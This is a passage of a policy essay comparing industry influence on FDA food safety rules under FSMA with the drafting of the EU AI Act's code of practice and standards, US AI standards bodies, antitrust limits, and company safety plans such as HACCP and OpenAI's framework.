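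Carvajal (2013), in *FSMA Preventive Controls and OMB*, pointed out that the FDA could still put the deleted testing and supplier checks into the final rule. Industry groups argued that this would require a second proposal, because the FDA had only asked for comments on these ideas and had not proposed any wording. The Center for Progressive Reform called this argument specious, since anyone could read the deleted wording in the posted drafts. The FDA took the safer course and issued a revised proposal, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2014), with full text on testing and suppliers.

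The FDA estimated that these additions, together with a duty to consider fraud such as the melamine case, would raise the rule's yearly cost to American companies from $319 million to $371 million. Only about $2 million of the extra $52 million would come from operations with 500 or more employees, though big manufacturers also own smaller plants, so their share was probably higher. Even so, the cost of testing seems too small to explain why large companies cared so much about it, and they may have worried more about who would see the results.

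The final rule kept requirements to test both food and factory premises, although many commenters wanted the FDA to put them in guidance, which has less legal force. But a factory has to test only where testing suits the plant, its food and the safety control, and the company first decides whether it does. The FDA gave examples to limit this discretion. A peanut butter factory must monitor its premises if the product is exposed before packaging, and a snack maker must test untreated spices that it adds after cooking if such spices have been linked to a pathogen. The FDA rejected other commenters' requests for compulsory tests of all high-risk finished foods.

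### The GMA's list of successes

In the GMA's 2016 slides, Warren Stone, its senior director for science policy, counted about 70 meetings with the FDA's leaders, or roughly two a month. In *GMA's Role in FSMA Rulemaking*, he puts the total by the time of the talk at "probably 100".

The slides then list 30 points in the final rule that the GMA had wanted. The first ten are in mock-biblical English, under the heading "The GMA FSMA Team Doth Decree". The rest, under the heading "And 20 More", are numbered 20 to 39, which makes the total look like 39. Another slide lists ten GMA recommendations that appear in a separate rule on food defence, which covers deliberate contamination.

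A lobbyist has a reason to claim as much credit as possible, and some of these claims are weak. One item is that companies need not validate, or prove in advance, that their sanitation controls, allergen controls and recall plans can work. The FDA had already exempted these three in its first proposal. The GMA may have influenced that proposal too, but the meetings it counted began only in the month the FDA published it. Other items overlap, including two on exempting warehouses.

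Like the GMA, the American Bakers Association (ABA) took credit for relief for warehouses. Food Safety News reports that the ABA said its members would probably escape the FDA's rules on warehouse temperatures because of "language in FSMA that was included at ABA's recommendation". If that is right, a small change to the statute in 2010 helped the ABA's members when the FDA wrote the rule years later, and lobbyists who knew the Act well began the rulemaking with an advantage.

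### Four of the claims compared with the text

The four items below matter more than most of the list because they concern what the FDA can find out about a company's problems. The FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015) contains the final rule's text and the agency's reasons.

| What the GMA counted as a success | Proposal of January 2013 | Revised proposal of September 2014 | Final rule of September 2015 |
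|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to review consumer complaints | No duty; FDA asked for comments | No duty | No duty |
| Laboratories need not send routine test results to the FDA | No testing required | Testing where appropriate | Testing where appropriate; FDA's "current thinking" is that results need not go to it |
| Flexible annual audits of suppliers | No supplier checks required | Yearly audit for the gravest hazards, unless the company documents that other checks are adequate | Same |
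| No FDA access to full audit reports, only to significant findings and corrections | No supplier checks required | Company must keep the audit's procedures, dates, conclusions and corrections of significant faults | Same, plus the supplier's name |

The binding text on these points hardly changed between the revised proposal of September 2014 and the final rule. If the GMA won these points, it did so mostly before that proposal or in the FDA's explanations of the rule.

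A requirement that companies review complaints was dropped during the White House review, before the public saw any draft. Supporters argued that the FDA already required such reviews for seafood and juice, that complaints had revealed many outbreaks, and that the work would cost almost nothing because companies read their complaints anyway. Opponents replied that most complaints are about quality and that some are false. The FDA agreed with those who thought that complaints help a company improve but are a poor way to verify a particular control. It encouraged companies to review them voluntarily, since they sometimes reveal a real danger such as an unlabelled allergen. That view is defensible, but the FDA had taken the opposite one in its 2011 draft and did not explain the change in its reply.

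The claim about test results depends on another part of the Act, which requires accredited laboratories to send certain results directly to the FDA. Commenters feared that this would apply to routine swabs of factory floors and machines, and that companies would then test less thoroughly for bacteria. The fear is reasonable, because a company that must report every positive result has a reason to take fewer samples. The FDA replied that routine tests do not address a known or suspected problem, so they should not have to be reported this way. It left the final decision to a later rule and said that its inspectors would look at the results when they visited. For many factories, though, the Act requires a visit only once every five years. The House's 2009 bill would have required high-risk plants to send in any results that showed dangerous contamination.

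Commenters on both sides wanted changes to the supplier audit rules, and the FDA refused them all. Some thought companies would pick the cheapest check unless audits were the norm. Others thought an audit gives only a snapshot of a supplier. The FDA kept its yearly audit for hazards that could kill or seriously harm people, and kept the exception that lets a company skip it. Its example was a trail mix maker that buys roasted peanuts from another firm in the same corporate group, under the same safety system. Some commenters asked that companies at least notify the FDA when they use the exception. The agency declined, so it may not learn that a company has skipped an audit until the next inspection.

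The GMA overstated its success on audit reports. The rule doesn't require a company to keep the full report for inspectors, but it doesn't rule out inspectors seeing one. When commenters asked the FDA to keep audit reports secret from the public, it said it would decide case by case. Others wanted to drop even the requirement to record an audit's conclusions and the faults corrected, arguing that suppliers would otherwise refuse unannounced audits. The FDA rejected this, objecting that the commenters seemed to want record-keeping to depend on "whether a business entity would want us to see information".

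### Wording that changed after 2014

Several less prominent items on the GMA's list do match changes between the revised proposal and the final rule:

- The FDA replaced the term "significant hazard" with "hazard requiring a preventive control".
- It let companies take account of a control's role in their whole safety system when deciding how to verify it.
- It exempted ingredients supplied for research from the supplier checks.
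- It allowed brokers and distributors to carry out supplier checks on a manufacturer's behalf, as long as the manufacturer reviewed the results.
- It let companies fix minor, isolated problems without the full procedure for corrective action.

These matches are better evidence of influence than the four larger claims, because each change followed comments that asked for something similar. But the FDA usually attributes requests to "some comments" without naming anyone, and many other companies and associations wanted the same flexibility. Covington's *FDA Publishes Final Rule on CGMPs, Hazard Analysis, and Preventive Controls* (2015) attributes the final rule's greater flexibility to the extensive feedback on the proposals. To separate the GMA's influence from everyone else's, a researcher would have to compare its dated letters and any notes of its meetings with successive drafts of the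 rule.

A less obvious way to soften a requirement is to move it from a binding rule into guidance. One of the GMA's ten recommendations on the food defence rule was to do this with the list of factory operations most open to tampering. Oldfield's interviewees saw an advantage in guidance because an agency can revise it more quickly as the science changes. But the agency cannot enforce guidance as it can a rule, and it need not consult everyone before changing the guidance.

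### Practical knowledge and bad advice

Some commenters improved the rule by telling the FDA about factory practices it had missed. The agency had proposed requiring companies to validate their controls within six weeks of starting production. Commenters pointed out that some foods are seasonal and that some plants make a food additive only a few times a year, so six weeks might not cover enough batches. The final rule allows 90 days, or longer with a written justification. The proposal also required companies to calibrate their measuring instruments. Commenters explained that some instruments cannot be calibrated, and the FDA now accepts an accuracy check instead, if the company replaces any faulty instrument it can't calibrate.

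Other advice would have made food more dangerous. Some commenters wanted to retest food after a positive result and ignore the first test if the second was negative, because mishandled samples can produce false alarms. The FDA refused because bacteria are often concentrated in one part of a batch, so a second sample can easily miss what the first one found. The FDA could tell this request apart from the request for 90 days because it employed people who understood microbiology. The two may sound equally sensible to someone without that training.

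### What small farms and small businesses won

Small-farm groups did at least as well as the GMA in the rulemaking, and the evidence for their influence is stronger. Wiseman (2021), in *The Implementation of the Food Safety Modernization Act*, compared the comments that farmers, large companies and public health groups submitted on three issues that had been disputed since the FDA's first proposals in 2013. The agency's revised proposals of September 2014 moved towards the small farms' position on all three.

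The first dispute was over the FDA's proposal that farmers wait nine months between spreading raw manure and harvesting a crop. Organic farmers, who rely on manure, objected that federal organic standards allowed much shorter waits. Consumer groups supported the nine-month wait as a precaution. Scientists knew little about how quickly bacteria die in soil, and the FDA put off the decision until it had more research.

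The second change was about packing. Under the first proposal, a farm that packed a neighbour's vegetables could have become a "facility", with the same duties as a factory. The FDA dropped this idea. But Wiseman notes that large industry groups had also objected to the rules on manure and packing, so these changes are weak evidence of small farms' power.

The third issue is a better test, because small farms were alone on one side of it. The FDA had proposed to exempt farms with sales of $25,000 or less, counting all the food they sold. Small-farm groups wanted the FDA to count only produce, so that a farm selling $20,000 of vegetables and $60,000 of milk would be exempt. Both the food industry and public health groups opposed a wider exemption. The retailers' association made much the same objection that large growers had made to the exemption in Congress. The FDA sided with the small farms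 anyway. Wiseman suggests that public enthusiasm for local food helped a scattered group to organise, which Stigler's theory would not predict.

Small manufacturers gained as well. Congress let the FDA define the "very small" food businesses it could exempt, and the FDA set the limit at $1 million in yearly sales, regardless of who their customers are. These businesses do not have to write a full safety plan or test their products. Even with this exemption in its revised proposal, the FDA expected operations with 20 or fewer employees to bear $227 million of the $371 million yearly cost. This heavy burden on small firms fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, though there are also far more small firms than large ones.

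Larger growers had a different advantage because they supplied expertise for the FDA's produce rule through the leafy greens agreements in California and Arizona. Members of the agreements had already worked out measurable standards for fields, and hoped the federal rule would match those standards closely enough to spare them a second set of requirements.

### The lawsuit over missed deadlines

Congress had set deadlines for the main rules, and the FDA missed them, partly because the White House review was slow. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued the agency and won. A settlement led to a court order requiring the FDA to finish the rules by the end of 2015.

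Several of Oldfield's interviewees in industry and government criticised the lawsuit for hurrying the FDA when it should have been getting the rules right. They had a point, since the agency was trying to write one set of rules for breweries, dairies and lettuce farms. But delay also harms people, as when the FDA spent eight years on an egg safety rule that came too late for the 2010 outbreak. A deadline also limits what a company can gain by asking for more study or another round of comments.

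Rulemaking is long, and the FDA has to satisfy the White House, Congress and the courts each time, so it is reluctant to reopen a finished rule. A concession that a lobbyist wins in the first version may therefore last for many years, even if the evidence behind it changes.

### Delays after a rule is final

Companies can still gain time after the FDA has finished a rule. Under Section 204 of the FSMA, the FDA had to require extra tracing records for high-risk foods, so that investigators could find the source of an outbreak faster. The agency published this traceability rule in November 2022 and gave companies until January 2026 to comply. Food trade groups asked for more time. In March 2025 the FDA said it would delay the deadline by 30 months, to July 2028. Congress later told the agency not to enforce the rule before then.

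The FDA moved the date from 2026 to 2028 because tracing works only if every company in the supply chain passes on accurate records, and even companies that were ready for 2026 doubted that their suppliers and customers would be. But a delay helps the unprepared companies most, and it makes early spending harder to justify. The required records are narrower than the House wanted in 2009, yet companies need not keep them until more than 17 years after the Act became law.

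## AI codes of practice and technical standards

The FDA met with the food industry but wrote the final rules itself. The European Union has delegated more of the work on AI, leaving most of the detail of its AI Act to others. The European Commission appointed outside experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose models. For "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, it asked private standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which are technical documents. Products that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law.

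### Drafting the European code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the code. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, while the other three covered safety duties that apply only to the most capable models. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the selection took account of the experts' independence, including any financial interests.

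An opening consultation received 427 submissions. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336 responses. The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but just before the duties it explains took effect on 2 August.

The process took about ten months, whereas the FDA spent more than four years on its main rule for food factories. A faster process leaves less time for lobbying but favours organisations with enough staff to answer a long draft within a few weeks.

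### Separate workshops for developers

The companies that build the models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission said it invited them as the code's "main addressees". Such meetings are useful because a chair who wants to know whether a safety test is feasible has to ask someone who has run it.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that the companies gained far too much from this arrangement. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, small businesses and academics, could not attend, and sources said they never received the minutes that the organisers had promised. In the general meetings, these participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions online beforehand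 and voted for the ones they liked, and officials normally considered the top ten. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops, which were for model providers only. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because developers were a small minority of the participants but had more time with the people writing the text.

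The dispute intensified again as the drafting ended. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the last stage.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, about the consultants who supported the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that one of them, Wavestone, had won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, and that another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised the written comments. Thirteen part-time experts with hundreds of submissions to read would depend heavily on such summaries. Christoph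 Demmke, a public management professor consulted by the campaigners, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

### One clause in four versions

Access to the drafting process matters only if it changes the text. The history is clearest for the clause on large-scale discrimination, for example by a model that many employers use to screen job applicants.

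| Version | How the code treats large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A systemic risk, which providers of the most capable models must assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but only if the discrimination is illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every provider must assess, but an example of the wider risks a provider must consider when deciding whether its model has others |

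Confidential papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical words, for the change made between the second and third drafts. The companies may have coordinated, or both may have copied a trade association. The AI Act's preamble, which predates this lobbying, also provides a statement of the public interest, because it mentions discrimination among the risks that powerful models can create. The case therefore comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than most of the food safety examples do.

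It still falls short, because the experts had a good reason to agree. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. The four risks that stayed compulsory are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three fairly obviously grow with a model's abilities, and manipulation probably does too. An expert could have drawn the line in the same place without any influence from lobbyists.

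The companies' influence is more plausible on copyright, where they had the most money at stake. Under the second draft, developers were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Someone at a non-profit that followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted risk mitigation and external evaluation, but far less than the copyright measures. The GMA had similarly accepted compulsory safety plans while fighting the fees.

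### Who signed, and what signing means

The code is voluntary, so the experts needed companies to accept it. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One campaigner thought the organisers would give companies "enough to get them to sign". Food makers never had this form of influence over the FDA, because its rules applied to them whether they agreed or not.

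Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. So did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

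The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But signing it does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised standard carries, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models, so the code remains the most detailed text for frontier developers.

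Even the code leaves questions open. A member of the European Parliament complained of possible discrepancies between its requirements and the Act's, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Each new round of interpretation gives companies another chance to argue for a less demanding reading, usually with fewer people watching.

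The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### How private committees write European standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which standards bodies write. For AI, this is the job of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies from 34 European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

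National standards bodies appoint experts to JTC 21, whose working groups draft each standard and try to reach consensus. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission assesses the resulting standard against the Act and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the reference is published.

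The European Commission said in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They can explain the law and warn of problems, but they cannot vote and do not take part in drafting. The Commission can refuse to approve a finished standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. A refusal leaves companies with no standard and the committee with months more work. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead, but the Commission said it had no plans to do so unless the standards proved inadequate.

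The Commission has more influence through reviewing drafts early than through its formal veto. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through every draft and found several faults, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet one of the Act's requirements, because "risk" has a different meaning in the standard. International management standards generally treat risk as anything that might affect an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers harm to people. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and still sell a system that harms people. Noticing this difference required officials who could read a technical document closely, much as the FDA needed microbiologists to see why retesting food was a bad idea.

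### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure came from a questionnaire that one of JTC 21's own task groups had launched in March 2025.

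Both descriptions are hard to check. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal other people's identity or affiliation without their consent. The questionnaire results are on a password-protected platform. Any count would also depend on who is considered independent, because a self-employed consultant may have AI companies as clients. Nor would a headcount show who does the drafting, which takes a lot of time that an employer has to pay for.

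The EU does pay for some of the other side's time. It supports four organisations that represent interests companies might neglect. These are the average annual grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average annual EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
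| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

The largest grant goes to an industry body, though one that represents small companies. Its leadership of a key working group is still useful, because small firms have good reasons to resist requirements that only a large company could afford. ANEC worked on the first finished AI standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The food case had no close equivalent. Consumer groups there relied for much of their campaign money on the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation that could change its priorities.

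Money does not help when experts are settling questions they should not settle. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, asks the EU to stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. A technical committee can reasonably decide how to measure a hiring system's error rate, but it has no special authority to decide how large a difference in errors between men and women is acceptable, because that is a political question.

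Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to hold the committee to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". That is probably right, but requiring experts to disclose their employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission objected to disclosure on the weaker ground that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which depends partly on selling documents.

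Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made finished standards more open than drafts. The court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission argues that minutes and drafts have no legal effect and so fall outside these rulings. In her November 2026 decision, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the standards seriously, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Without access to the drafts, researchers cannot compare successive versions of JTC 21's standards with the requests that came before them, as they can for the FDA's rules.

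### Why the standards came late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one that August. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI standards, says the delay arose because the work was complex, the standards bodies had limited resources, one of the largest European committees in memory had to reach consensus, and existing standards did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

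According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. A smaller group also makes it more important to know who employs its members, and choosing people who are already active favours organisations that could afford to take part from the beginning.

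The first standard, on how a company manages the quality of its AI systems, appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still unfinished that month.

By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies that build AI into products like toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect and remained in force.

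The late standards contributed to the postponement. The amending law's preamble refers to their delayed preparation, and the law firm Cooley calls it the main reason for the first of the two delays. Another reason was that some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies had also been asking for more time. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause.

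Company experts sit on a committee whose slowness delayed their employers' duties, which gives them an obvious reason to stall. No evidence has emerged that anyone did, and many companies also lose from delay because they have to design products without knowing what the rules will require. But the incentive to stall would have been much stronger under the Commission's first version of the amendment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or at a final deadline if that came first. A committee that included the regulated companies could then have put off the law until the deadline by failing to agree. The Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates instead.

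### Standards work in the United States

The American counterpart of the European standards system is mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that works on measurement and publishes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. In January 2023, after public workshops and two drafts, it released its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and reducing AI risks.

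Guidance like this can later gain legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives some companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A developer that helped NIST with its wording in 2022 may therefore have helped write part of a state law passed years later, without dealing with anyone in the state legislature.

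NIST's specialist centre for advanced AI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and voluntary standards. It has since tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and in early 2026 it began work on standards for AI agents. CAISI gives the government some expertise of its own, but it cannot force a company to hand over a model or follow a standard. It depends on the companies' goodwill for access, which could make its staff reluctant to propose standards the companies would strongly oppose.

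The developers also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum also publishes reports on subjects such as how to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. These reports are useful because the people who write them run the tests, and other companies can copy what works. They could also come to count as the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 mentions. If so, the largest developers would be setting the standard for their own safety frameworks, without the public comments that NIST invites or the independent chairs who wrote the European code.

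### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law treats competitors who jointly ask the government for rules very differently from competitors who agree on rules themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the leading AI developers to delay new models would leave customers with less to buy, and might be illegal even if the motive was good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and private groups could not decide for themselves that competition was dangerous.

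Lobbying has much stronger protection. In the 1950s a group of railways ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry that helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. (Stigler later studied the same two industries' conflict over truck weight laws.) The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the aim is to hurt a competitor. The protection disappears if the lobbying is a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a rival. So AI developers can jointly ask Congress for a compulsory slowdown, even if the slowdown would benefit them commercially.

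*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows the limits of this protection. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities turn into law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, and proposed that the code allow it. Steel conduit makers feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. It lost by 394 to 390. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, argued that it had in effect been lobbying lawmakers, since so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association's members included companies with a financial interest in the result, and nobody had elected or appointed them to act for the public.

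Under the ruling, companies may still help write private standards and argue for their position on its technical merits. The Court accepted that such standards can have great benefits when the process prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. Allied Tube lost only its automatic immunity, so a court could examine how it had behaved. By the same reasoning, developers advising CAISI on a standard have a good claim to protection because they are talking to the government, whereas developers who adopt a standard through the Frontier Model Forum are acting privately. Sharing a newly discovered weakness is unlikely to cause legal problems, but an agreement to refuse business to any company that ignores the Forum's standard might.

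On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers tested these limits by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim looks weak on those facts. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Urging the government to slow everyone down is also close to the protected kind of lobbying. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the claim, and even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about safety.

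Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for its *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for such guidance in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement on AI could reassure developers who want to compare test methods or warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would probably not cover an agreement to pause training, which would be much safer legally if Congress required the pause.

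## Safety plans that companies write for themselves

A code or technical standard has to suit every company that follows it. Food and AI laws also require each company to have its own safety plan, and let the company decide most of what goes into it. This is the most direct form of co-drafting, because each company writes the text it has to obey.

### A method from the space programme

Food safety plans are based on a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which the food company Pillsbury developed with NASA and a US Army laboratory in the 1960s to make food safe for astronauts. Testing the finished food could not give them enough confidence that it was safe. If one packet in a thousand is contaminated, a factory has to test about 3,000 packets for a 95 percent chance of finding a contaminated one, and the tests destroy the packets. Controlling the ingredients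 and each stage of production works better.

The FDA made HACCP compulsory for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001, and the Department of Agriculture also made it compulsory for meat and poultry. Section 103 of the FSMA exempts seafood and juice plants that already comply with those rules. For other plants, it goes further than HACCP by requiring "preventive controls", which include plant-wide measures such as cleaning and keeping allergens separate.

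### A plan for peanut butter

Section 103, in the FDA's text of the Act, sets out the steps of a plan. A peanut butter maker might deal with Salmonella like this:

1. **Hazard analysis.** The company writes down the hazards that it knows about or could reasonably foresee, including bacteria, pesticides, allergens and deliberate tampering. Salmonella can arrive on raw peanuts. It cannot grow in peanut butter, which is too dry, but it can survive there for months.
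2. **Preventive controls.** Roasting kills Salmonella, so the company sets a minimum temperature and time. It also keeps raw peanuts away from roasted ones, because no later step reliably kills the bacteria.
3. **Monitoring.** Staff record the roaster's temperature and speed for each batch.
4. **Corrective action.** If the roaster runs too cool, the company finds out why and checks the affected peanuts. It may not sell them unless it can be sure they are safe.
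5. **Verification.** The company checks that the roaster kills enough bacteria and that staff follow the plan. It might coat some peanuts with a harmless bacterium that resists heat as well as Salmonella does, roast them and count the survivors. It also swabs the factory for contamination.
6. **Records and revision.** The company keeps its records for at least two years. It repeats the hazard analysis at least every three years, and before any change in the factory that could create a new hazard. The FDA can also require a new analysis when scientists discover a hazard.

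If raw peanuts carry one Salmonella cell per 100 grams and roasting kills all but one cell in 100,000, about one living cell will remain in every ten tonnes. The FDA's juice rule requires a reduction at least that large in the most resistant germ likely to be present. The agency's preventive controls rule doesn't set a figure for peanuts, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

The company does not have to get its plan approved before it starts production. It only has to show the plan when the FDA asks, so an inspector may first read it years later. Running a factory that doesn't comply with section 103 is illegal, so an inspector can treat a plan that ignores an obvious hazard as a violation.

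The FDA has more control when a factory's food is likely to cause serious illness or death. The commissioner can suspend the factory's registration, but must offer the company a hearing within two business days. If the suspension stands, the company has to submit a plan for correcting the problem, which the FDA must review within 14 days. The company can't sell the factory's food again until the agency agrees.

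### The same steps for an AI model

OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and published it on 28 May. The framework also serves as a public summary for the EU's code of practice. Its treatment of cyberattacks follows roughly the same steps as the peanut butter plan.

OpenAI first lists the risks it will assess, the same four that the EU's code requires. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

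OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier can remove the bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a large scale. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

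Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a new tier, using scores it chose in advance as warning signs. It treats the model's measured ability as a minimum, because users may later find ways to make it perform better. A high score does not prove that the model has a dangerous capability, though a low score can help rule one out, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

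OpenAI does not release a model if too much risk remains after it adds safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, and what conditions might make that reasoning invalid. This resembles the food company's duty to repeat its hazard analysis when the factory changes. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether its published risk report needs updating.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older voluntary policy that it still uses, the company makes the decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group gives recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts.

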